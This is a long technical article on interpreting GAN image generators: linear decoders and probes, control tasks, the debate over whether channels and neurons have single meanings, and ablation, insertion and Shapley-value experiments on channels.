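
Xu and Zheng trained a linear decoder to name the object class of every pixel that a GAN generates. It computes

S = Σ up(Tᵢ · xᵢ),

where xᵢ stands for the activation maps of layer i, and Tᵢ is a table of weights with one row per object class and one column per channel. At each position of the grid, Tᵢ turns the channel values into one score per class. The function "up" enlarges these score maps to the size of the image, and the sum runs over all layers except the one that outputs the picture. Each pixel then gets the class with the highest total.

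The decoder is small: for the four inner layers of the DCGAN, which together have 960 channels, it would need 960 weights per class, regardless of image size. Because it applies the same weights at every position, it can learn that eyes belong in the upper middle only if the channels themselves carry information about position, which zero padding makes possible.

Xu and Zheng labelled 51,200 generated images per GAN with segmentation networks. One network divided faces into 15 regions, and another labelled objects such as beds and windows in bedrooms and churches. They tested the decoder on 10,000 other images and compared it with two nonlinear decoders. One passes each layer's maps through three convolutional layers before adding up the results. The other starts from the coarsest maps and refines its segmentation as the resolution increases. The scores are mean IoU in per cent, averaged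 over classes, so rare and common classes count equally.

| Generator and pictures | Linear | Nonlinear, layer by layer | Nonlinear, coarse to fine | Linear decoder's relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces | 65.5 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 1.6% |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 33.2 | 34.3 | 30.7 | 3.2% |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 51.3 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 3.2% |
| StyleGAN, faces | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 1.9% |
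| StyleGAN, bedrooms | 39.9 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 7.8% |
| StyleGAN, churches | 35.4 | 37.8 | 34.0 | 6.3% |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 1.7% |
| StyleGAN2, bedrooms | 53.9 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2, churches | 37.7 | 38.7 | 35.3 | 2.6% |

Xu and Zheng conclude that GANs encode the objects in a picture linearly. The small gaps between the linear and nonlinear decoders' scores support this, and on bedrooms and churches the linear decoder beat one of the nonlinear ones every time. The low absolute scores are harder to interpret. The 37.7% for churches could reflect rare classes, mistakes by the segmentation network or information that none of the three decoders could extract.

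The gaps may not come from nonlinearity. Both nonlinear decoders use 3×3 kernels, which include neighbouring cells, while the linear one classifies each pixel separately. Tritrong and colleagues tested the two factors separately, using a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, a single labelled face and ten classes. A linear decoder scored 74.0, and a decoder with two hidden layers that also used one pixel at a time scored 74.1. Convolutional decoders, which use the surrounding pixels too, scored 73.4, 75.2 and 77.9 as their size increased. With so few labels, at least, using neighbouring pixels helped more than nonlinearity did.

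The linear decoder of Xu and Zheng needed fewer labels than one might expect. On StyleGAN2 faces, it reached 70.2% with 16 labelled images, or 88.1% of its full result. The same number of images gave 78.3% of the full result for bedrooms and 73.5% for churches. With a single image, the shares were 69.8% for faces, 39.8% for bedrooms and 52.2% for churches. A single image supplies many labelled pixels, but they all show the same face or room.

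They also tried a decoder with no fitted weights. For 3,000 StyleGAN faces, they took each pixel's list of channel values, scaled it to length one and averaged the lists within each class. They then assigned every pixel to the class with the nearest average. This gave reasonable outlines, with errors that they attribute partly to inaccurate boundaries between classes. The result is stronger evidence of a simple code than a fitted decoder can give, although they judged the outlines by eye.

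### Comparing layers

The formula sums over all layers, so a score of 79.7% doesn't show which layers the classes can be decoded from. Tritrong and colleagues again trained their largest convolutional decoder on one labelled face, but gave it maps from only some of the layers.

| Grids of the maps used | Weighted IoU |
|---|---|
| 4×4 and 8×8 | 59.6 |
| 16×16 and 32×32 | 79.1 |
| 64×64 to 512×512 | 69.0 |
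| 4×4 to 32×32 | 75.2 |
| 16×16 to 512×512 | 75.0 |
| All, 4×4 to 512×512 | 77.9 |

Decoding worked best in the middle layers. This is consistent with the living-room generator, where object channels are most common in layers 4 to 6, and with Collins and colleagues, who judged by eye that the first 32×32 layer is the most semantic.

In the table, adding layers to the middle group lowered the score by as much as 4.1 points. The extra channels can't remove information, since a decoder could give them a weight of zero, but one labelled face isn't enough for it to learn which channels to ignore. The scores therefore measure how easily a decoder learns the parts of a face from one example, and the ranking of the layers might change with a thousand examples.

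Low resolution also limits the score of the earliest layers. In a 1024×1024 image, one cell of an 8×8 map covers 128×128 pixels, which is too coarse to outline an eye. Weighting each class by its number of pixels reduces this effect a little, because skin, hair and background count for more than eyes. Since the faces are aligned, a decoder that ignored the activations and always drew the average face would score well above zero. The earliest layers' score of 59.6 should be compared with that baseline.

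Tritrong and colleagues provide a partial baseline by applying the same method to networks that had learned other tasks from faces. With ten labelled faces, the GAN's maps scored 85.2, compared with 70.3 for those of an edge-detection network, 66.1 for those of a colourisation network, and 54.5 for those of a network that had only learned to smooth pictures. So almost any network that processes faces can provide a good share of the score, and the GAN adds substantially to it. A network working directly from pixels needed about 150 labelled faces to match the result that the GAN's maps gave with one.

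All of these scores are for object classes. To decode an output class, such as bedroom or living room, one would train a separate probe at each layer. Its input for each sample would be either all the layer's values or each channel's average over the grid. The averages discard spatial arrangement, so a room with the bed against the far wall could have the same averages as one with the bed in front.

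### What a successful probe establishes

Accuracy on the training samples means very little, because a linear probe on 512 numbers can perfectly separate any 513 affinely independent samples, whatever their labels. The DCGAN's layer 1 outputs 8,192 numbers, so after the ReLU a probe could probably classify several thousand randomly labelled images perfectly. Its accuracy on new samples would fall to 50%, which is why Xu and Zheng held out 10,000 images.

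A linear probe can classify fresh samples accurately even if the network hasn't formed the classes being tested. Before its ReLU, the DCGAN's layer 1 computes 8,192 weighted sums of 100 latent numbers. A linear probe can recover every latent number from these sums, and so can compute any other weighted sum of the latent numbers. We could choose 100 weights at random and label a sample "red" if the weighted sum of its latent numbers is positive and "blue" otherwise. The probe can learn to tell red from blue almost perfectly, although nothing in training would lead the network to represent either class.

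In a control task, the researcher trains the same probe on the same samples to predict labels that follow a consistent rule but mean nothing, then compares the two scores. If a probe at layer 1 scores 95% on bedrooms and 99% on the arbitrary labels "red" and "blue", the 95% is weak evidence that the layer represents bedrooms as a class. If the bedroom score rises over the following layers while the red and blue score falls, the layers are making the class easier to decode and arbitrary distinctions harder to decode. A thorough study would also test an untrained generator to measure how much the architecture contributes.

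Tritrong and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to a control task, though they did not intend it as one. They drew random shapes on a face, unrelated to any facial feature, and trained the decoder on those. It marked the same regions on other people's faces and in other head poses, even where the region was stretched or partly out of view. This is a strength of the method, as they say, but it also suggests that the maps may contain positions rather than classes. If the channels together indicate where on the face each pixel lies, a decoder can use that to mark any region, and the nose is no more a class inside the network than an arbitrary patch on the cheek. They showed these results as pictures, without scores, so natural parts may still be easier to learn.

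A probe can also give a large weight to a channel that contains no information about the class. Suppose channel 1 holds a + b and channel 2 holds only b, with a and b as before. Channel 2 is useless on its own, since its values have the same distribution for both classes. But subtracting it from channel 1 leaves exactly a, so the best probe has the weights 1 and −1. Ranking channels by the size of their weights would therefore rank these two equally, even though only channel 1 contains information about the class. The method of averages also fails here. The class averages differ only in channel 1, so it sorts by a + b and gets 63% right.

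The same example shows that editing a layer along a probe's weights can change more than the class. Adding 1 to channel 1 and −1 to channel 2 raises a by 2 but also lowers b by 1, so the picture might become darker as well as more like a bedroom. Adding to channel 1 alone would change only the class.

A probe also leaves open whether the later layers use what it reads. It could read the class from the first layer of a StyleGAN, for example, although the later layers don't depend on the copy of w there. One test is to remove the probe's direction from the layer and look at the picture. If h is the list of channel values and v the list of probe weights, the edited list is

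h − ((v · h)/(v · v)) × v,

for which this probe always gives zero. In the example, however, both channels then hold b + a/2, and a new probe could still sort 57% of samples. Removing one direction doesn't necessarily remove the class, so an unchanged picture is weak evidence that the generator makes no use of it.

Xu and Zheng drew layouts, marking for example where the hair should be, and used their decoder to search for a latent code whose maps decode to the drawn layout. With 16 labelled faces, the results agreed with the target layouts 40.0% of the time by their measure of accuracy, compared with 34.3% when the search used a full segmentation network instead. For churches, the full network did better, with 23.1% against 20.4%. The decoder's output therefore matches the image well enough to guide a search. But the search changes the latent code, which changes every layer, so its success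 doesn't show that the generator itself relies on the directions the decoder reads.

### The dispute over whether a channel has one meaning

If every channel had a single clear meaning, researchers could learn much more from looking at maps one at a time. Researchers disagree about whether channels are like this, and most of the evidence comes from language models. In those models, the counterpart of a channel is a neuron, which has one value for each word or piece of a word instead of a grid of values.

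Anthropic (2023) considered the neuron a poor unit for understanding networks, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Its best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons, provided that few of them are active at once. Three features fit into two channels like this:

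| Active feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, use its two values as weights and replace a negative result with zero. If only B is active, the reading is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. If A and B are both active, their values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. That interference is the price of the extra feature. Channel 1 meanwhile has the same value for B and C, so its map can't tell them apart. (In the example with room lighting the channels were mixed as well, but there two quantities shared two channels, and rotating the axes would separate them completely.)

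Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition. From the channel values h they compute a longer list of features

f = ReLU(E · h + e),

and rebuild h as D · f + c. Training adjusts the weights E and D and the offsets e and c to reduce the squared error plus λ times the sum of f, which keeps most features at zero for any one input. People then study the features in place of the neurons, and researchers have trained such autoencoders on image models too. For AlexNet, another image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that even principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

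In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence. The original demonstration of superposition in InceptionV1 was a car feature that appeared to be spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He distinguishes what can be decoded from what the network uses, arguing that a car someone can recover from dog neurons isn't stored there in any useful sense unless the network recovers it too. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

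Cammarata attributes the messy last layer of InceptionV1 to its architecture. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. In a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with one meaning on each side therefore counts as clean.

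The estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew in small steps, but someone who saw only the end result might count two. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audit behind the 90% as preliminary. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood.

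More systematic work followed in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2% of one model's neuron activations to zero on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons were enough to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They found that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant function, but acknowledge that some have several unrelated ones.

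Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, asked what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron adds the name "John" in two contexts that look unrelated, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without adding both at once.

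In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test of Tigges and colleagues on more models. Larger models needed more neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but those neurons were a smaller share of the total. Within one family, the number needed for each word piece rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The larger number makes any one prediction harder to explain in full, but the test doesn't examine whether each of those neurons has one meaning.

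| Work | Networks studied |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A small language model, with InceptionV1 as an example |
| *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* | AlexNet |
| Cammarata | InceptionV1 and variants of it; the language models Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3 |
| Tigges and colleagues | The language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Shone and Dunlap | Language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
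| inneratom-ai | 23 language models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters |

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that small groups of neurons that are active together steer three language models better than sparse autoencoder features do.

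### Whether the findings carry over to image generators

None of the networks in the table generates images, so the 90% figure may not apply to a GAN. InceptionV1 is the most similar to a GAN in that it is convolutional, but it works in the opposite direction, from image to class.

There are reasons to expect some of it to carry over. A ReLU acts on each channel separately, and so do the scales and shifts through which BigGAN and StyleGAN receive their label or code. In one step, a label can scale channel 1, but it can't scale the sum of two channels without changing their difference. Training may therefore favour generators in which useful distinctions correspond to single channels. The rotation test by Bau and colleagues also suggests that channels are special, because random mixtures of a classifier's channels matched far fewer objects than the channels themselves.

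In the living-room generator, however, people's descriptions agreed for only 201 of 512 channels (39%). This figure can't be fairly compared with 90%, because the criteria differ and people may have used different names for the same thing. But nobody has yet shown a figure near 90% for a GAN.

Architecture could also matter. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects language models to compress features in the residual stream, the running total that every block reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A DCGAN has no residual stream, so its channels both do the computing and carry all the information to the next layer, and the pressure to compress may fall directly on them. If Linsefors is right about language models, we can infer little from that about the DCGAN. A BigGAN,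 whose blocks have a bypass, may behave differently from both.

Probes would still be needed even if every channel had a single meaning. A generator could have one channel for beds, one for pillows and one for bedside lamps, but none that is active for every bedroom. The output class would then be visible only in the combination of channels. Something similar happens in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

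## Switching channels off and on

A probe can find a class in a layer even if the later layers don't use that information. To learn what they do use, researchers change some channels, run the rest of the generator and see how the picture changes. Ablation sets the chosen channels to zero, and insertion sets them to a high value.

### Measuring the effect of a set of channels

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues choose a set of channels U and some positions in the grid. Ablation sets the values there to 0, while insertion sets them to a constant k, which has one value per channel. For trees, k holds each channel's average activation where the picture shows a tree. The rest of the layer stays the same.

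The average causal effect of U on a class c is

δ(U → c) = average of s(picture after insertion) − average of s(picture after ablation),

where s is 1 at pixels that the segmentation network assigns to c and 0 elsewhere. The averages run over latent codes and positions. To make rare and common classes comparable, Bau and colleagues divide by the share of pixels that the class covers in unaltered pictures.

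Suppose trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, but cover 50% after insertion and 8% after ablation. The effect is (0.50 − 0.08) / 0.20 = 2.1. Ablation contributes 0.6 of this and can contribute at most 1, while insertion can contribute up to 4. A high value therefore doesn't prove that these channels are necessary for the trees the generator normally produces.

### Searching for a small set

A layer with 512 channels has about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give each channel a weight α between 0 and 1 and apply each intervention in part:

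ablated value = (1 − α) × r

inserted value = α × k + (1 − α) × r,

where r is the channel's original value. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights to minimise

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖,

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly the search penalises large weights. Each channel's starting weight is its IoU with the class divided by the highest IoU in the layer.

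Most positions in a church picture provide no information about doors, because the generator would never put one there. Each training batch is therefore split evenly between positions that already show the class and positions where it would appear if every channel were set to k. At the end, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero. This number is a convention that makes classes and generators comparable, so some objects may depend on many more channels.

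In church pictures, the channels found this way removed more trees than equally many channels with the highest IoU for trees. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a later layer draws a tree wherever

0.2A + B + C > 0.5.

Suppose channel A is 1 on every tree pixel, B only on the left half of each tree, and C only on the right half. A then has an IoU of 1 with trees, and B and C have 0.5 each. Suppose also that ablating A alone removes nothing. Ablating A and B, one of the two pairs with the highest IoUs, removes half of every tree, while ablating B and C removes the trees entirely. IoU measures where a channel is active, but it doesn't measure how strongly the channel affects the later layers or show which other channels have the same effect.

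IoU is still a useful guide. In 2020, Bau and colleagues selected 20 channels at layer 4 by IoU alone, and ablating them removed 53.3% of the tree pixels in 10,000 church pictures. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had stood. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed parts of the building that the trees then hid. But the later layers may have filled in the wall from its surroundings only after the tree channels were ablated. The Progressive GAN's normalisation across channels could contribute by amplifying whatever is left at a pixel. One could check whether the building channels at layer 4 are active behind the tree when no channels are ablated.

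### Objects that disappear and objects that shrink

In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 channels in a layer removed most of the people. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or most of the windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The result also depends on the type of scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes the generator replaced the window with a similar-looking object, such as a painting.

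Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must contain it, as with chairs in a conference room. If so, the experiment tells us something about the output class, since chairs would be part of how this generator makes a conference room.

The number of ablated channels is fixed, so another possible explanation is that some objects survive better because they occupy more channels. The living-room generator has 65 channels at layer 4 that match sofas, so ablating 20 would leave at least 45 of them intact. Tables and chairs may also occupy more channels than curtains do. Ablating the same share of each object's channels would help to separate the two explanations.

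### Channels that produce artefacts

Bau and colleagues also looked for channels that cause visible flaws in generated images. For each of the 512 channels at layer 4, they viewed the ten images that activated it most, and they marked 20 channels whose images had visible flaws. This took about ten minutes. Ablating those 20 channels lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random channels left it almost unchanged at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation.

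The FID was measured on 10,000 pictures chosen because the 20 flawed channels were highly active in them, so the improvement in an average picture is probably smaller. This selection also weakens the control, because the random channels may have been barely active in these pictures, and zeroing a barely active channel changes little. Zeroing 20 unflawed channels with equally high activations would be a stricter comparison.

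Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, labelled 2,000 generated pictures as normal or flawed and trained a classifier on them. They used the classifier to obtain a mask of the flawed region in each picture, then scored each channel by its IoU with these masks. They tested several corrections on 1,000 flawed pictures from each of three Progressive GANs. The table gives the FID.

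| Correction | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Ablating random channels | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Ablating channels whose top images have the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Ablating channels that match the flaw masks | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Weakening such channels in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| (Normal pictures, for comparison) | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

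Ablating random channels made the images worse here. The third row shows an automatic version of Bau and colleagues' method, which also made images of faces worse. Several channels often contributed to the same flaw. The top 20 channels did not include all the channels behind a texture error in churches, and the error remained until Tousi and colleagues selected 15 channels by hand. Ablating more channels removed more flaws but also degraded trees and buildings.

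Their best method therefore weakens channels rather than zeroing them outright. In layers 1 to 6, it multiplies the worst-scoring 20% of channels by 0.9 × (1 − score), so a channel with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its strength. People judged about half of the corrected pictures to be normal. In some faces, the correction removed the person's glasses along with the flaw, which suggests that these channels carry more than flaws.

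### Tracing a door from layer 4 to layer 14

In the church generator, Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door channels at a single cell of layer 4's 8×8 grid. When the cell was on a building, a door usually appeared, with a size, material and orientation that suited the wall. The same channel values produced no door in the sky or on a tree. They later tried every cell in 10,000 pictures and found that doors were easiest to add on top of an existing window.

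To find where the inserted door disappears, the researchers tracked the change through the later layers. They divided the change in each channel by that channel's average magnitude, then averaged the results within each layer. The effect of the insertion grew from layer 4 to a peak at layer 12. At layer 14, the effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

Some of this growth occurs because the change spreads over more of the map. At each new size, the Progressive GAN doubles the grid by copying values and then applies two 3×3 convolutions. A change in one inner cell of layer 4 can reach an area 6 cells wide on layer 6's 16-cell-wide grid, and 76 cells wide on layer 12's 128-cell-wide grid. The share of the map it can reach rises from under 2% at layer 4 to about 35% at layer 12, so the average over the whole map could grow even if the change got no stronger in any cell. This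 spread can't explain why the same insertion has less effect in the sky.

The door channels at layer 4 therefore don't fully determine whether a door appears. Bau and colleagues write that later layers can block the door, but don't say how. The information that blocks it could come from neighbouring cells or from the other 492 channels at the same cell, which still have the values for sky.

The painting experiments of Herdt and Maass point to the second source. They overwrite all the channels at a cell with values taken from another sample, and report that this lets them paint structures into any context, which was not possible with the door. In their tissue generator, they painted on a 6×6 grid of cells, each covering 256×256 pixels. When they kept the painted values and changed the random input, the chosen tissue stayed in place while the details varied. Overwriting every channel would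 also replace the sky channels, leaving nothing at that cell to conflict with the door. But Herdt and Maass did not repeat the door experiment, and they used different generators, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Contribution maps from Shapley values

The effect of ablating one channel depends on which others are on. The maps that Dixit and colleagues drew for their face generator average over this dependence with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Start with every filter off and switch them on one by one in random order. A filter's contribution is the change in the picture when its turn comes, averaged over all orders:

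γ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)].

Here n is the number of filters, S is the set of filters switched on before filter i, V(S) is the picture those filters produce, and the sum runs over all n! orders. The subtraction works pixel by pixel. The maps add up to the difference between the full picture and the one with every filter off.

With two channels there are only two orders. Suppose three pixels behave as follows:

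| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only channel 1 on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only channel 2 on | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Loss from ablating channel 1 alone** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Shapley value of channel 1** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Shapley value of channel 2** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

At pixel A, either channel is enough. Ablating one at a time would suggest that neither matters, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. At pixel C, both channels are necessary, but they get the same 0.4 as at A. The contribution map therefore doesn't distinguish redundant channels from necessary ones. Dixit and colleagues point out that individual contributions don't show redundancy between two units, and that detecting it would require analysing pairs.

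Nobody can run through all the orders of the generator's 1,987 filters, so the method samples some at random. Dixit and colleagues computed the maps for 32 generated faces. To group the filters, they correlated the maps with each other, ignored the sign of the correlation, and used an algorithm that finds densely connected groups in a network. (Ignoring the sign means that a filter that lightens the hair can land in the same group as one that darkens it.) They then set whole groups to zero:

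| Group removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Brown hair | The hair turns blond |
| Blond hair | The hair turns brown |
| Teeth | A smile with closed lips |
| Eyes and teeth | Closed lips, and an unrealistic dark shape around the eyes |

No hair colour is neutral, so hair that loses one colour has to take on another. Hair colour is therefore a different kind of class from "tree", which can be absent. Dixit and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failure with the eyes, which is that a face has a natural alternative to visible teeth but none to eyes.

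### Why early filters can affect features without matching objects

The first-layer filters that Dixit and colleagues display contribute to high-level facial features, while Bau and colleagues found almost no channels that matched objects in the first layer of their living-room generator. These findings can both be true because IoU compares where an object appears with where a channel is active, whereas a contribution map shows where the picture changes when a filter is on.

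Suppose a first-layer channel is on at every cell for the half of the faces with dark hair and off for the rest, and hair covers a quarter of each picture. The channel's IoU with hair is 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.20, less than the 0.25 of a channel that is on everywhere in every face. It agrees with the hair mask on only half of the pixels, and dissection would reject it. But if the later layers use the channel only where other channels indicate hair, switching it off changes only the hair, and its contribution map outlines the hair exactly.

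The training pictures matter too, because a first-layer filter can learn a fixed pattern that lands on the hair or eyes of aligned faces, but not on sofas, which can stand anywhere in a living room. The evidence also differs in strength, since Dixit and colleagues described a few selected filters by eye, while Bau and colleagues scored all 512 channels. To learn how much of the contrast comes from the method, someone would have to apply both methods to the same generator.

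### Activating one neuron at a time

Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks*, did the reverse of ablation by switching off everything in a layer except one neuron. Their network receives a chair's style, the viewpoint and transformations such as zoom. Unlike a GAN, it was trained by comparing its output with a rendered picture of that chair.

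| Layer, from input to output | Picture from one active neuron |
|---|---|
| First two fully connected layers, style only | Clear chairs that hardly differ |
| Next two fully connected layers | Less realistic chairs |
| Fifth fully connected layer and first upsampling layer | Blurry clouds |
| Last upsampling layers | Edges |

The clear chairs in the first row of the table may not come from the neuron, although the table seems to show chairs at the start and edges at the end. The viewpoint was fixed and the pictures hardly changed from neuron to neuron, so most of what they share probably comes from the rest of the network.

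The clouds are equally misleading about the middle of the network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the 8×8 maps of a real chair and kept only the central 2×2 cells, then 4×4, then 6×6. The chair was sharp wherever enough neighbouring cells were active and blurry towards the edge of the active region. So a cell that makes a cloud on its own can help to make a sharp chair leg when enough of its neighbours are also active.

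Single neurons were more informative when the others had normal values. In the fourth fully connected layer, raising one neuron's value while the rest kept the values of a real chair made that chair larger. Other neurons rotated it, stretched it or changed its colour. Dosovitskiy and colleagues say that activating neurons in isolation gives only a rough idea of a layer and can't show how the network functions.

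They also found maps in the last layer before the output that contain only a regular pattern and seem to add almost nothing to the picture. Setting these maps to zero covered the chair with fine, regular artefacts. They infer that the maps cancel a pattern caused by the upsampling. These channels may therefore only be correcting an error made elsewhere, though someone who saw only the ablation might conclude that they draw smooth surfaces.

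### Abnormal inputs

Zeroing a channel can give the later layers a combination of values that they never received in training. In that case, the damage is weak evidence of what the channel normally does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which is the loss of information about the particular sample, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false or contradictory information.

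Suppose a channel averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the next layer computes ReLU(x − 4). The result is normally about 1. Setting the channel to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its average and turns the result into 0, even though the channel varies little between samples. Setting it to 5 removes the same information about the sample but leaves the result at 1.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual alternatives to setting a channel to zero. Mean ablation uses the channel's average over many samples, and interchange ablation uses its value from another sample. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers such replacements because they keep the network closer to its usual activations. Li and Janson instead search for the constant that harms the network's performance least. In a small language model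 that had to complete sentences with the right name, the median component's effect under this method was 11.1% of its effect under zeroing and 33.0% of its effect under mean ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing accounted for most of the effect the older methods measured there.

The figure may not apply to object channels in a generator. A tree channel is probably close to zero wherever there is no tree, so zero is an ordinary value for it. Setting the channel to its average over all positions would put a faint tree signal everywhere, which is arguably stranger. The combination of values remains abnormal after zeroing, since the other channels at that cell may still indicate a tree.

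For comparisons between two classes, zero can also overshoot. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every intervention on a scale:

λ = (2v − a − b) / (a − b),

where a is the component's normal value, b its value in a matching sample of the opposite class, and v the value that replaces a. The intact network is at 1, a neutral value at 0 and a complete swap at −1. If a channel is 3 for a bedroom and 1 for a living room, setting it to zero gives λ = −4/2 = −2. The bedroom's channel is then further from normal than a living room's would be. If the two values are 3 and −3, zero is exactly neutral. The same operation can therefore be mild for one channel and extreme for another.

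Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) swap a group of channels between two generated pictures, which avoids made-up values, in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*. For each channel, they average the absolute change in every output pixel over many pairs to get an influence map. Unlike a Shapley map, an influence map is computed with all the other channels on and doesn't show the direction of the change. They grouped the maps of a DCGAN-like face generator and found three sets of channels, for the face, the hair and the background. Swapping one set transferred that feature and left the rest of the face largely intact.

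They also swapped channels between classes in a BigGAN. Swapping them between a koala and a teddy bear at the seventh block produced images including a teddy bear in a tree and a toy with a koala's colour. This comes closer to changing an output class than removing a tree does. But the later blocks still receive a class label directly, so the swapped channels don't determine the class on their own.

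Combining channel values from different samples can produce a combination that the network never produces itself, even if each value occurs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for most shapes that a layer's activations can form, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the values of two channels always stay within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from a sample at (1, 0) and the second from one at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Besserve and colleagues can guarantee a normal result if the swapped channels share no latent variables with the rest, but in a DCGAN all channels depend on the whole latent code, so the guarantee doesn't apply. They report that the FID of their swapped faces was only mildly worse than that of the originals. This suggests that the swapped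 faces are nearly as realistic, but it doesn't show that the network made them in its usual way.

Grant and colleagues consider some abnormal activations harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel the deviation, that layer's output doesn't change. A deviation is harmful when it activates a normally unused pathway, because the picture may then change as expected for the wrong reason. So if a tree disappears from the church generator's picture after ablation, that is good evidence that the channels can control trees, but weaker evidence about what normally makes the generator draw one.

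### Compensation by other channels

Ablation can also understate a channel's role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model strengthens the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation as the expected damage minus the actual damage. If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the other components have made up the remaining 0.3.

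Dixit and colleagues describe the closed-lip smile in similar terms and attribute it to adversarial training. But the weights don't change during an ablation, the discriminator isn't used, and the training they describe didn't reward the generator for working well with filters missing. The remaining filters may already produce a closed mouth, which the missing filters would have covered with teeth.

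Ahmad and colleagues explain how ablating a component can reduce the output less than expected, even without a backup component. Suppose a component contributes 1.0 to the output, and a later component always subtracts 0.3 times the first one's signal. Together they give 0.7. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 0.7 instead of 1.0. The later component follows the same rule throughout, although it looks as if another component had made up the missing 0.3.

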